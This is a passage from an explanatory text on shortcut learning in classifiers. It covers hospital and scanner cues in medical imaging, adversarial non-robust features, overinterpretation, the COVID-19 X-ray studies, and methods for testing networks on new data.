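This is above 0.85 as long as $p$ is below $0.10/0.45$, or about 22 per cent. If 10 per cent of cases come from new clinics, the cue is right 90.5 per cent of the time, more often than the intended feature, but if 40 per cent do, it is right only 77 per cent of the time.

The calculation treats all errors alike, which is seldom right in medicine. Suppose half the patients are ill, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed illness does $c$ units. If the intended feature errs equally often on ill and healthy patients, its average harm per patient is $0.075(1+c)$. On the same assumption, the cue's average harm at familiar clinics is $0.025(1+c)$. At new clinics, the harm depends on what the network does when the cue doesn't help. It might guess, call everyone healthy or call everyone ill, each of which is right 50 per cent of the time. The cue does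 less harm on average than the intended feature when the share of cases from new clinics is below the value in the table.

| Behaviour at new clinics | A miss costs the same as a false alarm | 5 times as much | 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Calls everyone healthy | 22% | 13% | 12% |
| Calls everyone ill | 22% | 86% | any share |

The cue's advantage in the last entry is mostly due to the intended feature's poor performance. When a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the intended feature gives an average loss of 0.825 per patient, compared with 0.5 for calling every patient ill. The designer should first lower the network's threshold for reporting illness, and then compare the two features again.

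Errors may also do more harm at new clinics, for instance because no specialist there would catch them. If each error at a new clinic does $k$ times as much harm as one at a familiar clinic, the threshold becomes $0.10/(0.10 + 0.35k)$. It falls to 12.5 per cent when $k$ is 2, and to about 5 per cent when $k$ is 5.

All these thresholds apply only when the requirement is for average accuracy. If the specification asks for 80 per cent accuracy at every clinic, the cue fails even if only one clinic is new. The fault is in the data if the designer asked for new clinics to be covered but trained only on familiar ones, and in the specification if nobody wrote down which clinics the system was for. The learning procedure is hardly to blame, since the cue was the more accurate feature on all the training data.

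The share of new clinics can also change after release, so a legitimate result may later stop being legitimate. If the network has learned both features and the designer knows which clinic each scan comes from, it is better to use the cue at familiar clinics and the intended feature at new ones. This gives an accuracy of $0.95 - 0.10p$, which is higher than either feature achieves alone on any mixture of familiar and new clinics.

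### A feature that someone can tamper with

A feature can also be fragile because tiny changes to the input reverse it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial images to such features. They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if

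$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0,$$

which means that on average it points towards the right label. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. An example might be a faint pattern of brightness spread over a whole photograph, which an attacker could reverse with equally faint changes. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust useful features, because both reduce the error on unaltered pictures.

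To show that such features exist, the team made a training set that looks entirely mislabelled to a person. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog very slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version of the experiment they chose each wrong label at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat". The second version is a much harsher test because a network that learned the visible shape of dogs would classify real dogs as cats.

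| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with wrong labels by a fixed scheme | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Even under the fixed scheme, the networks did far better than chance on unaltered photographs. If the alterations had relied only on patterns that occurred by chance in the original training sample, a network trained on the altered photographs would have learned those patterns and failed on new photographs.

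The online journal Distill published several replies together with the team's answers. The most damaging reply was that, in the version with random labels, the small alterations might carry faint traces of ordinary, robust features, which a new network could learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that this leakage accounts for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy he was explaining. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the team accepted that leakage happens but pointed to the fixed scheme, which they had designed partly to control for it. In that scheme the robust features favour the wrong answer, so traces of them could only lower the score. The fixed scheme is therefore the better evidence, although its accuracy is lower.

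Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the alterations are unnecessary by training a network on unaltered pictures whose labels were all wrong. The network still did well on the original test set. He concluded that the experiment is a special case of learning from another network's errors. Engstrom and colleagues replied that their own result works this way too. A mediocre network might label a horse as a frog because the background is green. A second network trained on that label learns to connect green with frogs, and is often right about real frogs, but only because green backgrounds do predict frogs.

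Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial images that do not depend on any property of the data. These images didn't fool other networks, and new networks could not learn to classify from them. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such cases exist and said they had never meant to exclude them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction and uses "adversarial bugs" for blind spots specific to one set of weights.

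When an altered picture fools a network, a designer can test it on a second, independently trained one. If it fools both, the two networks probably share a fragile feature, and retraining is unlikely to remove it. If it fools only the first, the more likely cause is a blind spot left by that training run, which would be a fault in the learning procedure.

When a network relies on a fragile feature, the training procedure has done what its designer asked. If the system has to withstand tampering, the fault is in a specification that covers only accuracy. If nobody has a reason to tamper with the system, the feature may be legitimate.

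The data also play a part, but perhaps a smaller one than Ilyas and colleagues first suggested. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the earlier experiment of removing fragile features from the training data, using CIFAR-10. Under a more reliable attack, this gave much less protection than first reported, with accuracy of about 12 per cent in one comparison. Removing fragile features is therefore no substitute for training that includes attacks.

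### A feature that means nothing to people

People can understand what a scanner type or a green background is, but networks can also classify a picture confidently and correctly from scraps in which people recognise nothing. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* and call it overinterpretation.

The team masked the pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose masking least reduced a trained network's confidence. They stopped when 5 per cent were left, about 50 of the picture's 1,024 pixels. A standard network classified 95.2 per cent of whole test pictures correctly and 94.8 per cent of these reduced pictures. When the team kept a random 5 per cent of the pixels instead, the network's accuracy fell to chance. Four people who looked at 100 of the reduced pictures were right 19 per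 cent of the time on average, which is above chance, perhaps because a patch of blue suggests a ship or an aeroplane.

The result on larger photographs was similar. An ImageNet network could recognise a pizza mainly from the plate and the table, and a traffic light from pixels in the sky.

Overfitting does not explain this, because the test pictures were new to the networks. The team also trained new networks on only the scraps. These networks were about as accurate on scraps of new pictures as networks trained on whole pictures were on new whole pictures. So the scraps carry a pattern that holds across the collection, and a network that relies on it would pass a test drawn from the same source.

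This second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that had seen the whole picture chose which pixels to keep. The choice itself can convey that network's answer, much as the altered pictures did for Ilyas and colleagues. Choosing pixels at random avoids this problem. Networks trained and tested on a random 5 per cent of pixels were right about half the time, so even a few scattered pixels carry a good deal of information about the class, though less than the whole picture. A network may also use the rest of a picture even when a few pixels would be enough.

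The scraps were specific to each network. A second network that differed only in its random starting weights correctly classified just 26 per cent of the scraps that the first had classified almost perfectly. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that the training data don't determine which rule a network learns, which D'Amour and colleagues described as underspecification.

There is some evidence that this matters in practice. The network needed fewer pixels for a confident answer on pictures it got wrong than on those it got right. This is surprising, because it was less confident about the pictures it got wrong and should have needed more pixels to reach the same confidence. Deleting a random fifth of the pixels from every picture, in training and in testing, worked as a simple remedy. It lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2 to 94.2 per cent, but raised accuracy on blurred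 and otherwise corrupted pictures from 75.1 to 80.4 per cent. Averaging the outputs of several networks increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer.

Carter and colleagues mostly blame the data. They mention a skin cancer detector that relied on rulers in the photographs, a clue like doctors' ink marks, which better photographs would have prevented. But the data are not to blame if the pattern holds wherever the system will be used and the only objection is that nobody can understand it. In that case, the feature is legitimate unless the specification requires an explanation. If the specification should require one but doesn't, the designer must add the requirement and change the training to suit. Ilyas and colleagues warn that an explanation cannot be both faithful to a network and meaningful to people while the network depends on features that people can't perceive.

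### Signal, noise or artifact

Such patterns may be what Buckner calls artifacts, which are partly a product of the method of observation. For example, when he cycled through one particular forest in Germany, the flickering sunlight reliably gave him the jagged visual disturbance of a migraine. The disturbance was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, even though it wasn't part of the forest.

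Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon, which appears when an engineer approximates a signal with a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves. The approximation overshoots next to the jump, however many waves it uses. The overshoot shows accurately where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal there. An engineer who knows what causes the overshoot can use it to locate the jump without mistaking it for part of the signal. Always filtering it out would remove a useful marker of the jump's location.

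Discarding every pattern that people find meaningless would therefore mean losing some useful ones. Buckner makes the point with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A stone is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald anyone has seen fits "grue" as well as "green", so we cannot tell from observation alone which of the two to expect after that date. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice features that helped their ancestors to survive. This is a reason to trust natural-looking features somewhat, but it is little help in judging the others, especially in tasks that no ancestor faced, such as predicting how a protein folds. Features that people cannot perceive can still be useful, as some birds' ability to see colours invisible to us is useful to them.

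Buckner proposes several ways to tell artifacts from properties of the object, the first of which is to sort fragile features into types. Goh (2019) began this work in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, and Buckner builds on it. Some fragile features are weak individually but could combine into a strong and robust one, and these seem worth keeping. Others mix a good robust feature with a useless fragile one, so the designer could keep only the good part. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) sorts fragile features differently. Some respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur together with meaningful ones, while others respond to artifacts of the dataset that have no connection with anything meaningful. Only the second group gives a designer a clear reason to suspect a problem with how the pictures were collected.

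Buckner next proposes triangulation, which he takes from sociology. If several quite different methods find the same pattern, it is less likely to be a product of any one of them. Li and colleagues in effect ran this test. They made sets of pictures that contained only robust features or only non-robust ones, and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three trained the network without labels to match altered copies of a picture, fill in hidden patches or remove added noise. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, as a fraction of what the same method achieved with ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored at least 0.79 with every method. The non-robust features worked well with labels but scored as low as 0.31 without them.

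Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning rather than real features. Their result suggests that these features depend on the method, as artifacts do. But a method that works without labels may miss a pattern simply because it is faint, and that pattern would still help a designer who has labels. The conclusion also depends on what the experimenter varies. Adversarial images carried over well between networks with different architectures, as long as all of them had learned from labels, so a test that varied only the architecture would have counted the same features as real. As Buckner foresaw, researchers can't be sure which choices to vary until they know which choices produce which patterns. The scraps that Carter and colleagues found are a clearer case, because they failed to carry over even between two copies of one network.

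His last proposal is intervention. Treating the migraine would not change the forest. Similarly, someone who wants to design a drug needs features that change the outcome when a chemist changes them, and changing an artifact will not do that. A designer who only wants predictions may use an artifact without fully understanding it. But the accuracy of those predictions depends on the method of observation staying the same, so the designer should test the network again whenever the camera, the image processing or the network changes.

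## Testing on new data to separate overfitting from shortcuts

A network that performs poorly on new examples may have memorised its training sample or learned a shortcut, or the new examples may be harder. These causes have different remedies, so the designer needs to know which one applies. It helps to run the tests in a fixed order, starting with unseen examples from the same source, then adding training data from that source, and finally using examples from changed conditions. An unnoticed fault in the first test can make overfitting look like a shortcut in the last test.

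### The gap between training and test accuracy

The same-source test gives the train-test gap, which is the accuracy on the training examples minus the accuracy on unseen ones. The designer should measure both accuracies with the finished network, because many procedures distort the pictures or switch off parts of the network at random during training, which makes the accuracy they log too low.

The test accuracy $A$ is an estimate from a sample of $n$ examples, with a standard error of

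$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}} .$$

If a network gets 900 of 1,000 test pictures right, its test accuracy is 90 per cent, with a standard error of 0.95 percentage points and a 95 per cent margin of about 1.9 points either way. A training accuracy of 99 per cent would then be a sign of overfitting, but 91 per cent would not.

The formula assumes that the test examples are independent. They aren't if 250 patients supplied four X-rays each, because a network that misreads one of a patient's images will often misread the others. With $m$ images per patient and a correlation $\rho$ between errors on the same patient, a test of $n$ images is only as precise as one with $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent images. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 1,000 images count as 400, and the margin grows to 2.9 points.

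A large gap between training and test accuracy is not a fault in itself. A network that classifies all its training pictures and 92 per cent of new ones correctly is more useful than one that scores 88 per cent on both. Test accuracy shows whether the network meets its requirement, and if it doesn't, the gap helps to explain why. A low test score with a small gap suggests that the network has learned too little rather than memorised too much.

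### Leaks and repeated use of the test set

The test examples also have to be new to the network. If a designer splits the data by image instead of by patient, some patients will have images in both the training and test sets, and the network can then gain accuracy by recognising the patient. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* (2026) compares the two splits for a network that screens photographs of the eye for 15 diseases. It reports the AUC, which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The average AUC was 0.976 with the split by image and 0.934 with the split by patient. Macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms at a fixed threshold, fell from 0.931 to 0.623. Memorised patients don't account for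 the whole fall, because regrouping the patients also changed the mix of cases.

In a small clinical evaluation, the same network was right in only 64.7 per cent of 68 cases. A designer who knew only this figure and the excellent result of the first test would probably have suspected a shortcut.

Test data usually leaks into a language model through its training text, which may include the test questions and their answers if it covers a large part of the web. The designer can search that text, if it is available, for long runs of words from the test, or write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops.

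A test set also becomes less reliable the more often it is used to choose between networks. Suppose a designer trains 20 networks that each have a true accuracy of 90 per cent, tests them all on the same 1,000 pictures and reports the best score. If their errors were independent, that score would average about 91.8 per cent through luck alone. Networks tend to fail on the same pictures, so the real overestimate is smaller, but it grows with the number of networks tested. Designers usually guard against this by comparing versions on a separate tuning set and using the test set once, at the end.

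### Adding data from the same source

If the test set is clean and the gap between training and test accuracy is still large, the designer can train again with more data from the same source. If no more is available, training on a quarter, a half and all of the existing data shows how the gap changes with sample size. Overfitting should shrink as the sample grows. To see whether a shortcut remains, the designer also has to measure accuracy on examples where the suspected cue doesn't predict the correct answer.

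More data from the same source usually leaves a shortcut in place, but sometimes it removes one. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built artificial data with a core feature that can separate the two classes perfectly, a shortcut that is right 90 per cent of the time, and 1,024 noise features. A logistic regression, which classifies by a single weighted sum, gave the shortcut considerable weight until it was trained on thousands of examples.

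Overfitting can help a classifier keep relying on a shortcut. Suppose the shortcut gets nine examples in ten right. With a small sample, the classifier can memorise the exceptions using noise in the data. Memorising gets harder as the exceptions multiply, and only the core feature explains them all. More data may therefore slowly reduce reliance on the shortcut if the data contain exceptions to it, but not if, for example, every cow stands on grass. So an improvement with more data does not prove that the problem was only overfitting.

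Training on data from a new source is a different experiment from testing on it. *Deep Learning for the Pathologic Diagnosis of Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2023) describes a classifier of liver tumours that reached an AUC of only 0.745 on slides from an outside hospital. When the researchers added some of that hospital's slides to the training data, the AUC on its remaining slides rose to 1.000, while performance on the original sources did not improve significantly. The classifier may have stopped relying on a cue that failed at the outside hospital, or it may have learned another cue that works only there. Testing it on slides from a hospital not used in training would help to distinguish these explanations.

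### Changing the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia detector that learned to recognise hospitals. The researchers used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. For the two sources that supplied training data, they kept all of a patient's images on one side of the split. They also stopped training once performance on a tuning set stopped improving. These precautions make ordinary overfitting an unlikely explanation for their results. The table gives the AUC of three networks on four test sets.

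| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled test, far higher than it scored at either hospital alone. Within each hospital, it was about as good as the network trained only there. The higher pooled score came from comparing patients across hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of the images showed pneumonia, against 1.2 per cent at the NIH, so a network can do much better on the pooled test by rating every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia.

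A short calculation shows how much. Let $a$ be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and $b$ the share of other images that do. A rule that looks only at the hospital has an AUC of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2} .$$

In the whole collection, $a$ is about 0.91 and $b$ about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their test set and obtained 0.861 without using anything in the images.

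The network whose score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana still scored highest of the three networks there. Most of the drop came from an inflated same-source score. A designer who chose the network with the smallest drop would have picked one that did no better in Indiana, and possibly worse.

The team built five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, to show that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. The overall pneumonia rate was 5 per cent in every cohort, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

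| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC, pooled same-source test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on the same-source test. Only the network trained on the balanced cohort showed no significant difference between its scores on that test and on the Indiana images. It is less clear that the unbalanced networks did worse than the balanced one in Indiana, because the images from there included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95 per cent interval for the lowest Indiana score runs from 0.552 to 0.730, which overlaps with the balanced network's interval of 0.645 to 0.819.

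Removing the metal tokens from the X-rays would not have solved the problem. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of NIH and Mount Sinai images. In a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the regions in an average image were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty.

Using data from a single hospital does not prevent shortcuts either. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1 per cent on the wards and 32.8 per cent in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

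### COVID-19 and the limits of an outside test

An even more extreme case arose early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many teams took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this practice in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their Dataset I combined 408 positive images, largely from scientific publications, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. For Dataset II, they took both positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain, expecting fewer shortcuts.

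DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on Dataset I had an AUC of 0.992 on unseen images from the same dataset, but only 0.76 on Dataset II. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. In the reverse test, the AUC of networks trained on Dataset II fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Positive and negative images from one region can still differ in hospital, period and equipment.

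The team then tested simpler networks, which had the same problem, so excess capacity was not the cause. The definition of a positive case also differed between the two datasets, since many of the Valencia patients had a positive laboratory test but perhaps no visible signs in the lungs. The gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted such signs.

Next they edited the X-rays, which carry small markers that show the left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the collections. Swapping the markers between one positive and one negative image raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image from about one in a million to roughly even. This effect was significantly larger than that of swapping random patches of the same size, which they did 1,000 times as a baseline. This is strong evidence that the markers mattered in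 those images, though we can't tell from one pair how much they mattered on average.

Even the score of 0.76 may be too high, because some shortcuts work at both sites and an outside test can't reveal them. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, and patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. Zech and colleagues mention a cue that may exist everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. It would then score well at any hospital that tests it on treated patients, but miss untreated ones in an emergency department.

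The researchers audited hundreds of networks. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they found that better data made a large difference but architecture made little. They advise each institution to contribute both positive and negative cases.

A designer can also test the data before training the main network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used "shortcut detectives", networks that each look for one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can tell positive from negative cases, the shortcut is present. The detectives found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The test covers only the properties for which someone has built a detective.

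The drop in performance on new data is often small. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviewed six recent studies, several of which reported small drops. The AUC of a network that distinguished COVID-19 from influenza on CT scans fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and that of one for prostate cancer fell from 0.95 to 0.91. These results are reassuring for the sites concerned, but they are weak evidence about whether the networks rely on cues that the sites share.

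### Tests that break one cue

A new hospital changes many things at once, so a drop in performance there does not show which cue the network relied on. A designer who already suspects a particular cue can change only that cue. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) did this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* with "dominoes", pictures made by stacking two small images. The lower image was the core feature and the upper one a potential shortcut, and in training each predicted the label perfectly. The researchers then blanked out the upper image.

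| Upper image (potential shortcut) | Lower image (core) | Same-source accuracy | Accuracy with the upper image blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or car | Coat or dress | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Handwritten 0 or 1 | Coat or dress | 99.95% | 50.8% |

The aeroplanes and cars were harder to learn than the clothes, and the network trained with them did not use them. The digits were easier to learn than the clothes, and the network trained with them performed at chance without them. Murali and colleagues call the first kind of spurious feature benign and the second harmful. The two networks score almost the same on test data from the same source as their training data, and the one that did not learn to recognise clothes scores slightly higher.

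The first row also serves as a control, showing that the blanking alone can't explain the collapse in the second row. A half-blank picture is unlike anything in the training data, which might confuse a network, but the same blanking did almost no harm when the network had learned the clothes.

McCoy and colleagues published a classic text example in 2019, a test for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, if the second sentence uses only words from the first, it usually follows. Their test included pairs where this pattern fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". BERT and other models of the time did well on the ordinary test but wrongly classified the second sentence as following in most of these pairs.

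That result is now historical. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* still counts large language models among the systems that exploit shortcuts in particular datasets, but it relies on a 2024 study, and models have changed greatly since. A high score on the 2019 sentences wouldn't show that current models avoid shortcuts, because the sentences have been public for years and the models may have trained on them. To test a current model, a designer should write new pairs with the same structure.

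The cleanest tests change the input in a way that provably does not change the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* contains one, the Rubber Ruler Test. The model predicts how likely one search program is to beat another at finding the lowest point of a mathematical landscape. Both programs only check which of two points is lower, so stretching the landscape unevenly while keeping the order of the heights does not change how they search.

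The model's $R^2$, the share of the variation it explains, fell from 0.85 on the original landscapes to 0.23 on the stretched ones. A second model, limited to features that stretching cannot affect, scored 0.45 on both. The same-source test would have ranked the worse model higher. However, if the search programs do use the heights, stretching also changes the right answer, and a drop may only mean that the model's predictions did not change to match.

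### Generating tests feature by feature

All these tests depend on someone suspecting a cue. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, a program that searches for cues automatically. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator with thousands of internal controls, many of which change one recognisable property, such as eyebrow height or lighting.

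Detect first generates a picture and calculates which controls most affect the tested network's output. It changes these one at a time and keeps each change that lowers the network's score for its current answer by more than 40 per cent. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then compares the original with the altered version. If the change is irrelevant to the task, Detect records a spurious feature. If it is relevant, Detect adjusts the change until the network's answer changes, which shows the network's boundary between the classes.

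The team tried this on two networks that detect glasses in photographs of faces. A ResNet-50 with all its weights trained for the task was right 99.70 per cent of the time, and a vision transformer whose main part stayed fixed during training was right 99.17 per cent of the time. Of the influential changes, 329 of 415 concerned the glasses for the ResNet, but only 55 of 168 did for the transformer. The ResNet's spurious features included eyebrows and clothing, and the transformer's included the width of the face and the exposure of the picture.

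These counts depend on how well the generator changes one property without changing others, which it does imperfectly. For example, a change to the eyebrows may also shift the shading around the glasses. A drop in confidence also does not mean that the network's answer has become wrong. Chen and colleagues do not trust a general vision-language model to judge which changes are relevant in fields such as medicine. The method is most informative for networks that are already accurate, because weak networks make many errors unrelated to shortcuts.

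The generated pictures can also serve as training data. Retraining the ResNet's last layer on a mixture with 20 per cent generated pictures raised its accuracy on difficult generated pictures from 93.5 to 100 per cent, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 99.7 per cent. But the generated pictures used for training and testing came from the same generator, so this test doesn't show whether the repair works on difficult pictures from other sources.

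### What counts as a shortcut

Detect labels a feature spurious if it influences the network but is unrelated to the task. Two formal definitions from 2026 use different criteria. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, described earlier, defines a spurious feature in terms of the data, as one that adds information about the label during training but not in use.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning* instead measures the errors of a particular network on pairs of examples. To find out whether feature $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to feature $\beta$, the designer collects pairs that differ in $\alpha$ but agree in $\beta$, and other pairs that agree in $\alpha$ but differ in $\beta$. For each set $k$, the score $S_k$ is

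$$S_k = P(\text{same answer}) - P(\text{same label}),$$

and the shortcut bias is $(S_\beta - S_\alpha)/2$. If it is positive, $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to $\beta$.

The network that told stars from moons by location gives different answers for two stars in different places, although they have the same label, so $S_\alpha = 0 - 1 = -1$. It gives the same answer for a star and a moon in the same place, although they have different labels, so $S_\beta = 1 - 0 = 1$. Its bias is 1, the highest possible value. A network that used shape would have a bias of 0. The calculation needs pictures in which shape and location indicate different labels, so the designer can't do it on the training data.

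The table compares what the two definitions count.

| Case | Extra information in training only | Errors on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stars and moons, with a network that goes by location | Not a shortcut, because shape already determines the label | A shortcut |
| Ink marks that reveal a doctor's opinion in training but not in use, with a network that relies on them | A shortcut | A shortcut, if following the ink causes more errors than following the look of the lesion |
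| The same ink marks, with a network that ignores them | A spurious feature, but no shortcut learning | Not a shortcut |
| A network that makes errors only because it memorised its sample | Not a shortcut | Usually a shortcut |

The last entry follows from a theorem in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning*. If some core feature always gives the right label, and the network is right only some of the time, then some feature is a shortcut relative to the core one. The network's own answer usually qualifies as that shortcut, because it is also a property of the input with one value per class. This definition can measure how far a named cue misleads a network, but it can't separate shortcuts from overfitting, so the designer still needs the same-source test.

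### Classifiers that model the whole input

Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given the input, $p(y \mid x)$. A generative classifier learns what inputs of each class look like, $p(x \mid y)$, and chooses the class with the highest $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. Li, Kumar and Pathak used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. They add noise to a picture, have the model remove it once given the label "waterbird" and once given "landbird", and pick the label with the smaller error.

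They compared this with ordinary training and two remedies for shortcuts. "Just Train Twice" trains a second network with extra weight on examples the first got wrong, and the other remedy balances the classes. None of the methods used information about which cue to avoid. Each cell gives the same-source accuracy, followed by the accuracy under changed conditions or on the worst-served group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Train twice | Balanced classes | Generative |
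|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 88.1 / 32.9 | 90.8 / 31.6 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 / 50.5 | 91.9 / 42.1 | 94.1 / 68.9 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides, new hospital) | 95.2 / 78.3 | 88.1 / 65.8 | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 / 27.5 | 52.1 / 31.8 | 39.3 / 26.1 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 / 53.3 | 89.2 / 55.6 | 90.1 / 58.1 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

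The generative classifier had the best second figure on all five datasets. Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute this to the training signal. Once a discriminative network can classify most examples by the background, its loss on them is close to zero, so training on them barely changes it. A generative model has to account for the whole picture, including the bird, so it keeps learning from every example. Consistent with this explanation, measurements on the comments showed that the signal from typical examples soon vanished in the discriminative network but not in the generative one.

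The team also tested other explanations. Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds. On the comments, they trained the same architecture to model the text without regard to the label and to predict the label afterwards, which left its accuracy at about 35 per cent on the group where it did worst. The benefit appeared only when the model learned to model the text of each class.

A generative classifier relies most on consistent features, whether or not they are the intended ones. In the artificial data with the 90 per cent shortcut, a simple generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after only 16 examples, because the core feature varied so little within each class. When the core feature was made four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both kinds of test. Nothing obvious would stop it from relying on a cue like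 the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays, which can be more consistent than the signs of disease.

The method was also less accurate on test data from the same source as the training data, both on CelebA and on the comments, where the gap was almost 11 points. On CelebA, balancing the classes came within half a point of the method on the worst-served group and did better overall. Classifying a picture also takes many passes through the model for every class, and Li, Kumar and Pathak describe the current amount of computation as impractically high.

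### How the tests mislead

A drop in accuracy on new data may only mean that the new examples are harder. Blurred images, careless labels or milder cases lower the accuracy of any network. Zech and colleagues point out that accuracy can also be higher on outside data than on data from the original source, for instance if a doctor has picked only clear cases. As a control, the designer can compare aligned examples in the new data, where the suspected cue still points to the right label, with conflicting ones, where it points to the wrong label. Harder images should lower accuracy on both, while a shortcut mainly lowers it on the conflicting examples.

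Whether an AUC falls below 0.5 on new data can also help identify the cause, because harder examples push it towards 0.5 but not below. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* (2026) reports two simple classifiers of heart sounds with AUCs of 0.670 and 0.690 on their own source but only 0.305 and 0.324 on one outside collection. They ranked the recordings largely the wrong way round, which noise alone would not cause, so either a cue had reversed or the two collections defined their labels differently.

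Accuracy can also change because the mix of patients changes. In the study of eye diseases, 21 per cent of the test images were normal, compared with 51 per cent of the clinical cases. Suppose a network recognises 95 per cent of ill patients and 60 per cent of healthy ones. Its overall accuracy is about 88 per cent with the first mix and 77 per cent with the second, although its accuracy for each group is the same. The designer should therefore report the two rates separately, or use the AUC, which does not depend on the proportion of healthy patients.

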